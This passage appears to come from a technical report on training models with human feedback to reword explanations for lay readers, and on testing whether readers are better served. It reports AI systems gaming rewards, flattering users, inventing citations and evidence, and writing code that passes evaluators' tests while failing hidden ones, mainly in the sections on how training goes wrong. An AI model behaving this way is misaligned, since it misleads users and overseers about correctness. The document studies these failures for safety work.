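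People often mention a conclusion when they explain it, so leaks aren't always a fault. By the simulator's estimate, human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time for the common-sense questions and 97% for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But a leak makes the simulator's accuracy a poor measure of what else the explanation conveys.

Hase and colleagues therefore split the explanations into those that leak and those that don't. For each group, they measured how many percentage points the explanations added to the simulator's accuracy over seeing the question alone, then averaged the two results. By this measure, human explanations added 14.7 points on the common-sense questions and 4.3 on the sentence task.

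They also turned the idea into a reward:

reward = α × P(output | question and explanation) − (1 − α) × P(output | explanation alone)

Each P is the probability that the simulator assigns to the model's actual output, and α sets the balance between the two terms. With α at 0.5, an explanation that leads to a probability of 0.95 both with and without the question gets a reward of 0. One that leads to 0.8 with the question and 0.4 without it gets a reward of 0.2.

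Training on this objective worked poorly. In one approach, the researchers trained the explaining model directly through the simulator, without reinforcement learning. Only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, a rise from −15.8 to −10.1. That score was still negative, so even those explanations misled the simulator on average. Training with reinforcement learning was unstable, and one model's score fell from −1.3 to −9.2.

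#### Self-CTRL

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had much better results with a different set-up in *Self-CTRL*. The model describes how it generally handles a class of requests, and separately responds to a particular request from that class. It writes the description without seeing the response, so it can't copy one into the other. The reward is high when the description predicts the response. Training can change the descriptions to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the descriptions, or both.

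In the first experiment, a model imitated biased coins by writing sequences of heads and tails. It could produce roughly the right mix for coins whose bias it hadn't been given, but it couldn't state that bias. The reward was the log-probability of the model's own flips under the bias it stated. If seven of ten flips were heads, a stated bias of 0.7 would make the sequence about 2.3 times as probable as a stated bias of 0.5. The researchers trained the model on 40 such coins and tested it on ten others. On those ten, the R² between the stated bias and the share of heads in the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained on the true biases of 90 coins reached 0.62. When stated biases were compared with the coins' true biases instead, that model did somewhat better than Self-CTRL, scoring 0.69 to 0.63.

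The second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requests that test safety rules. The model had to state a rule for what it would refuse, what it would write and under which conditions. No formula can check whether a response complies with such a rule, so a jury of language-model judges assessed each one.

To test the rules, the researchers asked another model, Gemini, to predict whether the trained model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests. The simulatability gain in the table is the improvement in Gemini's accuracy when given the rule, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If Gemini was right 70% of the time without a rule, a gain of 0.81 would raise that to about 94%. A negative gain means the rule made Gemini's predictions worse. Gemini also wrote new requests that the model should refuse under its stated rule, and the next column shows how often the model did refuse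 them. The last column gives the share of attacks in HarmBench, a safety test, that got a harmful response.

| What training changed | Simulatability gain | Refused as stated | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | under 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Training the explanations made the model much more predictable to Gemini, while training the behaviour made it much safer. Behaviour training also made the model refuse 10% of harmless requests instead of 1%.

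Without precautions, the model tended to claim that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict and useless for predicting its behavior. To counter this, the researchers used the structured question about refusals and judges from opposing ethical schools, who should disagree about a vague rule. The training data also needs requests on both sides of the rule. Another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that its stated limits could hardly be tested during training.

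Pres and colleagues train the source explanation to match the system's behaviour, which addresses faithfulness, a problem that rewording can't repair. Using the same reward for the rewording step could even work against meaning preservation. Suppose that, according to the source, a model refuses discriminatory requests, but the model usually complies. Changing the explanation to "it usually complies" would predict the behaviour better and get a higher reward, but it would contradict the source. It makes more sense to correct the source with a simulatability reward first, then train the rewording to keep its meaning.

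### What human feedback could add

All the training rewards in these studies come from known answers, formulas or other models, so none of this work is RLHF. People only tested or rated the results. Human judgements could help most where a small model is a poor substitute for the intended reader.

Hase and colleagues found signs of that mismatch when three of them acted as simulators. People were better at predicting human answers, and models were better at predicting model answers, with an average difference of 12.8 percentage points. An explanation that suits a small verifier may similarly leave out a step a patient needs.

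The question the team asks people matters. Hase and colleagues also collected 902 quality ratings from crowdworkers. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer, and the ratings had no clear relation to the leakage-adjusted score. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour explanations that state their conclusion. Asking readers which text is more convincing would be worse, since the sneaky prover is trained to be convincing, and people's approval can rise without the text becoming more correct.

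It would be better to ask readers whether the conclusion is right, using texts for which the team knows the answer. The team could make a copy of each rewording with the conclusion changed, and show the two versions to different readers. A rewording would score well if its readers accepted the conclusion and readers of the altered copy rejected the changed one. The one-sentence version of the test result would score badly, because "9%" and "90%" look equally plausible there. Version A would score better, because its counts contradict a changed conclusion. If the team trained a reward model to predict these scores, the method would be RLHF with a reward for checkability instead of general preference.

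This reward need not take much human time. The 15,983 judgements in the main study by Kirchner and colleagues took at most about 200 hours, at 45 seconds each, while the labelers for the 2020 summarisation study spent thousands of hours. Patients would probably need more than 45 seconds per text, though, and nobody seems to have tried this reward on rewordings.

### Summaries of model reasoning

Some AI products already give users reworded explanations of a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often show users a summary instead. OpenAI (2024) reports in its system card for the model o1 that a separate summariser model writes the summaries in ChatGPT.

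Anthropic made the thought process visible when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but users now never receive the raw chain of thought, according to *Thinking*, its guide for developers. Instead, a different model summarizes the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning doesn't receive the summary. Anthropic says that it does this to prevent misuse and that the summaries preserve the key ideas. Many of its newer models return no reasoning text by default.

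In its description of the summaries, Anthropic does not explain how it trained the summariser. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using the Claude 4 models through Amazon, mentions that the summariser's prompt may change, so the summariser works from written instructions. It is unclear whether human comparisons, an automatic reward or neither also shaped it.

A user who sees only the summary can't check it against the reasoning, and the reasoning may itself be unfaithful. OpenAI calls it an open research question whether chains of thought accurately reflect a model's thinking, but they can still contain information the user needs. In 43 of 102,443 cases, an automated monitor flagged an answer that contained made-up information even though the chain of thought showed signs that it was made up. In one case, a user asked for academic papers, and the model listed some although its chain of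 thought suggested that it could not look up references. A summary that omitted that part would still read well, and the user would have less reason to suspect that the papers might not exist.

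## How the training goes wrong and what helps

A list of invented papers can satisfy a reader who never looks them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the difference between an answer that is sourced and one that merely looks sourced shows only when someone checks, and that preference training skips this laborious step. The general problem is called reward hacking, where a policy scores well on a stand-in for the goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Over-optimisation, padding, flattery and persuasive errors are all versions of it, though an ordinary programming mistake can do just as much damage.

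### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could push a policy before the reward model's scores became useless. They trained several summarising policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different weight on the KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers' preference for the summaries fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries.

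Rewards written as formulas have the same problem. When the researchers picked the best of many samples by ROUGE, a word-overlap formula, quality peaked sooner and much lower than with the reward model. ROUGE also became less useful as the summaries improved. It matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

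A rising reward is a warning sign if independent judgements stay flat or fall, and a team that tracks only the reward will miss it.

#### Curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Measuring the decline precisely would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the truth and used it to label pairs of answers. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised against a small reward model and measured the results with the large one.

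They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that these formulas fitted the true gain:

- Best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln(d))

The number a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of a and b, and b falls as the reward model gets larger. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

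To show the shapes, the table uses invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. The starting policy has a gain of 0, and the unit of gain is one standard deviation of the true reward.

| Method | KL divergence | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Best of 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| Best of 1,400 (peak) | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| Best of 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
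| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning (peak) | 55 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning | 400 | 0.02 |

In this example, best-of-n achieves about four fifths of its largest possible gain with 16 samples. Going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 takes over 40 times as much computation and makes the text worse. In the real experiments, reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n and reached a somewhat higher peak, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method is little help in choosing a safe one for the other.

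The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 samples, and it also fit the results of a later experiment with up to 60,000.

#### Why quality falls

Simple random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall, because texts with higher scores would still be better on average. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, and that normally distributed noise adds a variance of 0.5 to the scores. If a text scores 3 points above the mean, its true quality is on average only 2 points above the mean, and noise accounts for the other point.

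Gao and colleagues think the fall happens mainly because the reward model is scoring texts unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length even when the extra length no longer helps.

More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. These reward models started from plain language models, so a team that starts from an existing reward model may need fewer comparisons. The policy's size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

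At any given divergence, the true score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the related point that the penalty limits how much damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't repair the reward. Whatever beta a team uses, it should save copies of the policy throughout training and have experts choose among them.

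Collecting fresh comparisons addresses the cause more directly. If a team covers the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula adds b × d × ln(k) to the gain. At the peak in the table, two rounds would raise the gain from 1.48 to 2.50. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate, and it is probably optimistic because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

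#### Later findings

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's choices as the ground truth. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the shape of the curve remains uncertain.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They model optimisation as choosing among texts whose quality follows a bell curve. When m is large, the best of m such texts is on average about √(2 ln(m)) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M texts and provide no basis for preferring any other text, so the possible gain grows no faster than √ln(M), however long training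 continues.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the truth and much smaller ones trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The √ln(M) curve fitted closely, though for the smallest reward model ln(M) fitted almost as well. On the √ln(M) curve, about 10,000 comparisons are enough for half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, which is encouraging for a small project. The safe KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify an increase of about 2.3. They have yet to test the rule with human preferences or policy training.

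The harm from a reward model's errors also depends on which texts it scores wrongly. In the analysis from *Chasing the Tail* (2025), errors among the highest-scoring texts may do little visible harm at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows. Optimisation makes those texts more common. For rewordings, this is a reason to spend more of experts' time on pairs of good texts that differ in one subtle error, and less on pairs where one text is hopeless.

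Some researchers report reward models that resist the decline. In *APLOT* (2025), the true score kept rising across the full range of best-of-n sampling tested. However, the "true" score again came from another reward model, and it could still fall beyond that range. Aouad and colleagues also cite work in which combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation. According to the title of one cited paper, such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking.

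*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) proposes auditing texts during training and penalizing the model when a text's reward is higher than its true quality justifies. Its experiments check 10% of the training samples against a trusted reward. A run of 600 steps with 512 texts each produces about 307,000 texts, so auditing a tenth of them means about 31,000 checks. A program can do that many, but few teams could pay experts to. Human auditors would have to concentrate on the riskiest texts, such as those on which several reward models disagree.

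### Length and formatting

A rater who prefers a longer text may be right, since it can contain more information, but a reward model goes wrong when it learns to reward length itself. The larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues recognised improved summaries almost as often as people did (82.8% against 84.1%), but it did much worse when the improvement shortened the summary. Gao and colleagues also saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

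Headings and lists can work in the same way. They make a text look organised before anyone has read it, and the DPO-trained answer that Lambert printed was full of them. They can also harm an explanation by removing the links between its steps. In rewording A of the positive test result, the patient can tell from the word "so" that the last count follows from the earlier ones. Splitting the rewording into bullet points could easily remove that link.

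The warning sign is that length, or the number of list items, rises along with the reward while readers find the texts no clearer. One remedy is to estimate the effect of length separately when training the reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + g × (words in A − words in B))

The policy then trains on r alone, without the length term. A team can add similar terms for headings and list items. Stiennon and colleagues made a comparable adjustment when they evaluated their summaries, and the policies kept most of their advantage over the reference summaries.

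The correction can go wrong when the extra words are useful. A has 57 words, B has 43 and C has 22. If g is estimated at 0.02 per word, removing the length effect from the hurried raters' scores cuts A's lead over the technical C from 0.9 to 0.2 and widens the false B's lead over A from 0.6 to 0.88. That would be fair if raters simply liked long texts, but if they preferred A to C because A explains the calculation, the correction penalizes A for its explanation. To separate the effect of length from that of explanation, the team can include pairs in which one text is a padded copy of the other, with the same claims and steps.

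Correcting for length doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. In the 2024 study of DPO and related methods, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse. Smaller models also relied more heavily on simple features such as length, which a hospital should watch for if it trains a small model to run on its own computers.

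### Flattery

Suppose a patient asks, "The test is 90% accurate, so I'm 90% likely to be ill. Can you explain that more simply?" One rewording agrees with her, while a correct one has to tell her that she is wrong. If she rates the answers, the one that agrees with her has an advantage unrelated to its quality. Researchers call the habit of telling people what they want to hear sycophancy.

Training can turn raters' mild preference for agreement into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose the reference model agrees with a mistaken reader in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores those answers 0.5 higher than the rest. That gap means raters choose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time. The formula for the best policy then gives an agreement rate of 29% at a beta of 1 and 75% at a beta of 0.2.

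In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but the trial was little protection because users' approval was part of the problem. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery among its release checks and went ahead.

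A test for flattery needs questions with known answers. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 200 hotel reviews, half genuine and half fabricated. A model that accepts more than 50% as truthful is too credulous. This test measures whether a model accepts what it reads as true, which isn't quite the same as whether it gives in to the user.

For rewordings, a more direct test would send the same source with two requests, one from a reader who thinks she is almost certainly ill and one from a reader who thinks she is almost certainly healthy. The tone can differ, but both answers should give 9%. The team could also include such pairs in training and penalise any difference in the claims. It is probably better to show raters the reader's opinion, together with the source and its list of claims. Hiding the opinion would remove the temptation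 to reward agreement, but the raters could not tell whether the text corrects her misunderstanding.

### Persuasion without correctness

The curves of Gao and colleagues measure how far a small reward model departs from a large one whose judgements count as true by definition. They therefore leave out an important source of error, which is that in practice the labels can be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

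#### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers used PPO to train two versions of Llama-2-7B. One used a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

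In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they used an automatic reward that imitated their evaluators. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. Because the reward was automatic, only the first task used RLHF by a strict definition.

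Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

#### What changed

Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely improved. The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

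| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few easily misled people don't explain the result. Evaluators also didn't try less hard, since they used the full three minutes for questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

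Both the original and the trained question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes revealed its error by arguing for one answer and then switching to the other, while the trained model stuck to its wrong answer.

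The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its evaluator caught the error.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on these models it did little better than guessing.

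#### Rewarding true correctness

In a control experiment, the researchers used the same kind of training but rewarded the models only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People also accepted wrong outputs far less often than after the main training, which supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem.

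However, this training did not reliably produce good explanations. It did not reward the question-answering model for improving its arguments, which left many evaluators unsure. The arithmetic solutions of Kirchner and colleagues became hard to read for a similar reason. A patient needs a text that is correct and convinces for sound reasons.

#### Objections

The study's obvious weakness is its three-minute time limit. A 5,000-token passage takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read, so nobody could finish one in that time. Evaluators were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF, and people with more time might have caught many of the errors. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ with evaluators of different ability, other kinds of feedback or other tasks. They defend the time limit by arguing that real feedback often comes from untrained visitors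 who spend about a minute on each judgement.

The question-answering task raises another doubt. According to the paper's description of its training data, the policy and the task-specific reward model received the question and the two answers, but not the passage. If so, the policy could do little except guess an answer and argue for it, and the reward model couldn't check quotations against the passage. The control shows that correctness could improve somewhat, but the set-up still favoured persuasion.

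In the programming task, the researchers chose a reward that a program could earn by passing two easy tests, so the programs unsurprisingly came to pass easy tests. More interestingly, they also passed new tests written by the evaluators.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* calls the experiment the closest earlier result but studies a different behaviour. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training on approval can make errors harder to spot. The size of the effect probably depends heavily on how much the judges can check.

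### A reversed sign

A software bug can spoil the training even when the labelers' judgements are sound. While Ziegler and colleagues were training GPT-2 to write cheerful text, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what labelers disliked most. A reversed reward alone would normally produce gibberish, which is easy to notice, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the two errors together kept the text fluent. The labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that kind of text. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out only when training had finished.

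A better reward makes this mistake more dangerous. In the earlier example with an accurate checker, the best policy at a beta of 0.2 wrote A 98% of the time. If the sign of that reward were reversed and the penalty still worked, the policy would write the false B more than 99% of the time.

The researchers suggested letting any labeler stop the training, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. Before training begins, the team can also run a few steps on texts whose ranking it already knows and confirm that the better ones become more likely. This test catches a reversed sign but would miss subtler faults, such as a program that swaps the labels on one comparison in ten, so somebody still has to read samples while the model trains.

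### Whether better judges can solve the problem

Raters' mistakes would remain even if the code were correct and the reward model perfect. With enough comparisons, a reward model can learn exactly what raters prefer, including the errors they overlook and the flattery they enjoy. On this view, the failures come from limits of human judgement that no training algorithm can remove. They may also get worse as models improve, because the remaining errors will be harder to see. A model could also mislead developers who read its samples, and Wen and colleagues include themselves among the people at risk.

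The agentic scaffolding paper extends the argument to safety measures. Many of these rely on people to correct a model, and if each correction also teaches the model to agree with people, the measures could strengthen the behaviour they are meant to prevent.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, human judgement was good enough to define the correct answers, but it failed when people had only a few minutes. Three to five readers had settled each question, and people had written the full sets of tests for the programs, all without time limits. Stiennon and colleagues likewise got much better judgements than the 2019 study by training their labelers and answering their questions.

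Giving evaluators more time isn't enough, though. The task-specific reward model was trained on judgements from evaluators with no time limit, yet it led to the largest rise in wrong verdicts. Careful judgements are much less useful if the reward model doesn't have access to the evidence behind them.

AI assistance may help raters where extra time doesn't. Researchers have tried having AI systems break a task into parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate each other in front of a judge. Wen and colleagues note that most of this work hasn't tested whether the help exposes subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters here. An assistant trained on the same raters' approval might also miss the same errors they do.

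Rewording is one of the easier tasks for raters to judge. The source is usually short, and a rater with a list of its claims can check a reworded paragraph in a few minutes, even if they couldn't solve the original problem. The list doesn't help them find errors in the source itself. That takes someone who understands the subject, and for some explanations of AI systems there may be nobody who does.

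## Testing whether readers are better served

Because rewordings are quick to check, a team can test its finished model properly. The test should use the source explanations set aside before training. For each one, the team needs the source, a rewording by the trained model and, as a baseline, one by an ordinary prompted model.

The reward model can't be used to test whether readers are better served, even if it was accurate on ordinary pairs, because training pushed the policy towards whatever it scores highly, including text it wrongly scores highly. The raters who supplied the comparisons would probably overlook the same errors, and Wen and colleagues found that training on approval can make errors harder to spot. The team therefore needs new judges, including experts and intended readers, and any AI judge should come from a different model family than the reward model.

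The tests below are listed from easiest to hardest to arrange. The order matters because asking patients to study a text is pointless if an expert would have rejected it.

### Checking every claim

Experts first compare each rewording with a list of the source's claims, marking each claim as kept, altered or dropped, and noting anything added. The team should report these counts separately, along with the share of texts that contain at least one serious error. An average such as "97% of claims kept" could result from trivial omissions in many texts or dangerous ones in a few.

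If experts find no errors in 100 texts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 300 error-free texts, the upper limit is about 1%.

Automatic similarity scores are a poor replacement for this count. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries of scientific papers at three levels of difficulty. It listed the separate facts in the hardest version, which used sentences from the paper, and counted how many remained in the easier ones. The simplest expert-written summaries kept 48% of the facts, while summaries by GPT-3.5, which was instructed to explain details instead of removing them, kept 98%. BERTScore, the similarity measure used in the abstract-simplifying study, rose only from 0.88 to 0.91.

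A claim check can show that a rewording preserves the meaning of its source, but it can't show that anyone understands the text. Rewording C, the technical version of the positive test result, would pass easily. The check also assumes that the source is correct, so it can't reveal if the original explanation is unfaithful.

### Blind comparisons at equal length

Next, new readers see two rewordings of the same source in random order, without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the one they prefer. The two texts should be close in length, say within 10% of each other. The team should also run some comparisons without this restriction, because some explanations need more words.

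The number of comparisons depends on the question. Suppose the team wants to estimate the trained model's win rate to within 5 percentage points. Near a win rate of 50%, the usual 95% margin of error for n independent comparisons is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

Setting the margin to 0.05 gives n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 385.

That is too few to detect a small advantage reliably. If readers truly prefer the trained model 55% of the time, the measured rate will come out below 55% in about half of all such tests, and the team will then be unable to rule out a tie. For an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, the number is

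n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²

or about 780. The 0.84 is the extra allowance that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%. A true win rate of 60% would need only about 194 comparisons.

These figures assume that every comparison is independent. If 20 people judge each of 39 pairs, they produce 780 judgements, but people who judge the same pair tend to agree. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between their answers, the 780 judgements carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. Using many sources with one or two judgements each is better.

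A preference test measures which text readers like, which matters because people may not finish a text they dislike. It doesn't measure what they learned, so rewording B could win even if readers learned less from it.

### Comprehension questions

Intended readers then answer questions about the text. For the test result, one question could be "Of 100 people with a positive result, about how many are ill?" A reader of A should answer nine, and a reader of B would probably answer 90. Another could be "If the disease were more common, would that number rise or fall?" The patient can't copy that answer from the page, so it better tests whether she followed the reasoning.

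An expert should write the questions from the source before seeing any rewording, so that their wording doesn't favour one version. Each reader should see only one version, because someone who read A before C could answer from what they remembered of A. Another group should answer without reading anything, to show how much people already knew.

Comprehension tests need more people than preference tests. If 60% of readers answer a question correctly after reading the prompted version and 70% after reading the trained one, a test needs about 356 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking each reader several questions reduces that number, but not proportionally, because a reader who answers one question correctly is more likely to answer the others correctly.

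#### Readers who already know the topic

August and colleagues offer the best evidence that the benefit of plain text depends on the reader. They ran three studies with 199, 191 and 203 people recruited online. Each person read summaries of three papers, with one summary at each level of difficulty, and rated them from 1 to 5. The papers came from popular posts on Reddit's science forum.

The table gives results for people who had never heard of the topic. Each gain is how many points higher they rated the simplest version than the hardest, which averaged 483 words.

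| Writer of the simplest version | Facts kept | Average words | Gain in ease of reading | Gain in confidence of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 48% | 359 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| GPT-3, free to drop details | 42% | 259 | 1.64 | 1.10 |
| GPT-3.5, told to keep details | 98% | 1,005 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The last row is the closest to rewording, since a rewording has to keep every claim. Most of the advantage disappeared in that row. Its texts were also twice as long as the originals, so their length may have contributed to the loss as much as the amount of information did.

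Simpler text did not help people who already knew something about the topic. In the first two studies, the readers most familiar with the topic rated all three versions about the same, but opened fewer of the five sections when the summary was simple. The difference was 0.68 sections in the first study and 0.90 in the second. In the third study, readers who were moderately familiar with the topic skipped more sections with the middle version, not the simplest. Across all three studies, people most often skipped the section on the research's limitations.

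There is little evidence about expert readers. Nobody in the first study claimed to have written research papers on a topic they read about. In the second, which didn't require workers to have the recruitment site's "Master" status, people made that claim in 54 of 573 ratings, though some of those claims were probably false.

In these studies, "understanding" means how confident readers were that they understood. Nobody tested their comprehension, so a reader of B could have given it the highest rating. The researchers had also checked the generated texts, and in the second study they replaced 14 of 120 passages because of errors. Patients using a rewording model at home wouldn't have that check.

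#### A textbook trial

In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), Google's LearnLM team tested what people learned from Learn Your Way, a system that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite textbook chapters for a student's school grade and interests. For instance, it might illustrate Newton's third law with an example from basketball. The team didn't train the model further for the rewriting, so the trial isn't a test of RLHF for rewording.

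Sixty students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area studied a chapter on how the adolescent brain develops. Half of them, chosen at random, used Learn Your Way, and the others read the ordinary chapter in a PDF reader. They had 20 to 40 minutes to study, then took a 15-minute test. Three days later, 58 of them completed a shorter test. The Learn Your Way group scored higher on both tests (p = 0.03 each time, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 3% of such trials).

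A larger share of students also found it enjoyable, 90% compared with 57% for the PDF reader. The gap was much smaller, 97% to 87%, on whether the tool had helped them understand the content well.

This is better evidence than self-rated confidence, but it doesn't show that rewording helped. Learn Your Way also includes quizzes, narrated slides, audio lessons and diagrams, and every student in that group used the quizzes. Answering questions and getting feedback is known to help memory, so the quizzes alone might explain the result. A third group with only the reworded text would have separated the effect of rewording from that of the quizzes. But with 30 students in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and the effect of rewording alone is likely to be smaller.

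### Predicting what a system will do

When the source explains an AI system's behaviour, readers can also try to predict that behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of this task. In forward simulation, people read an input and the explanation, then predict the output. The explanation may reveal the output, which is the leakage problem from the section on checkable explanations. In counterfactual simulation, people see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered input.

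*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) used the second version. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even if it taught them something about birds.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four steps:

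1. The model answered a yes-or-no question that required some reasoning, and explained its answer either before or after giving it.
2. Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation.
3. Three crowdworkers, who had passed an entrance test, judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each new question. If it didn't, the researchers set that question aside.
4. The model answered the remaining questions, and the researchers counted how often its answers matched what people had inferred.

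Precision, the share of matches, averaged about 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing between yes and no. GPT-4 scored 81.1% when it explained before answering and 83.9% when it explained afterwards, while GPT-3.5 scored about 77% in both orders. In one mismatch, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Morocco, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. On a second task, predicting which of two replies people would prefer, precision ranged from 85% to 93%, but GPT-4 made the inferences instead of people.

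To check the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the test can detect a very bad explanation.

They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. Among the four explanations of the same question, plausibility had almost no relation to precision, with a correlation of 0.012. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388, so the scores weren't just noise. Noise probably isn't hiding a strong relation either, because even if only 30% of the variation in each measure were real, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation only to 0.04.

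Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval, as in RLHF, might not make explanations more precise. This is a reasonable inference from the correlation, but they didn't train a model on preferences and measure what changed. They also had no group that made predictions without the explanation, so we can't tell from the 80% how much the explanations helped.

#### Later results

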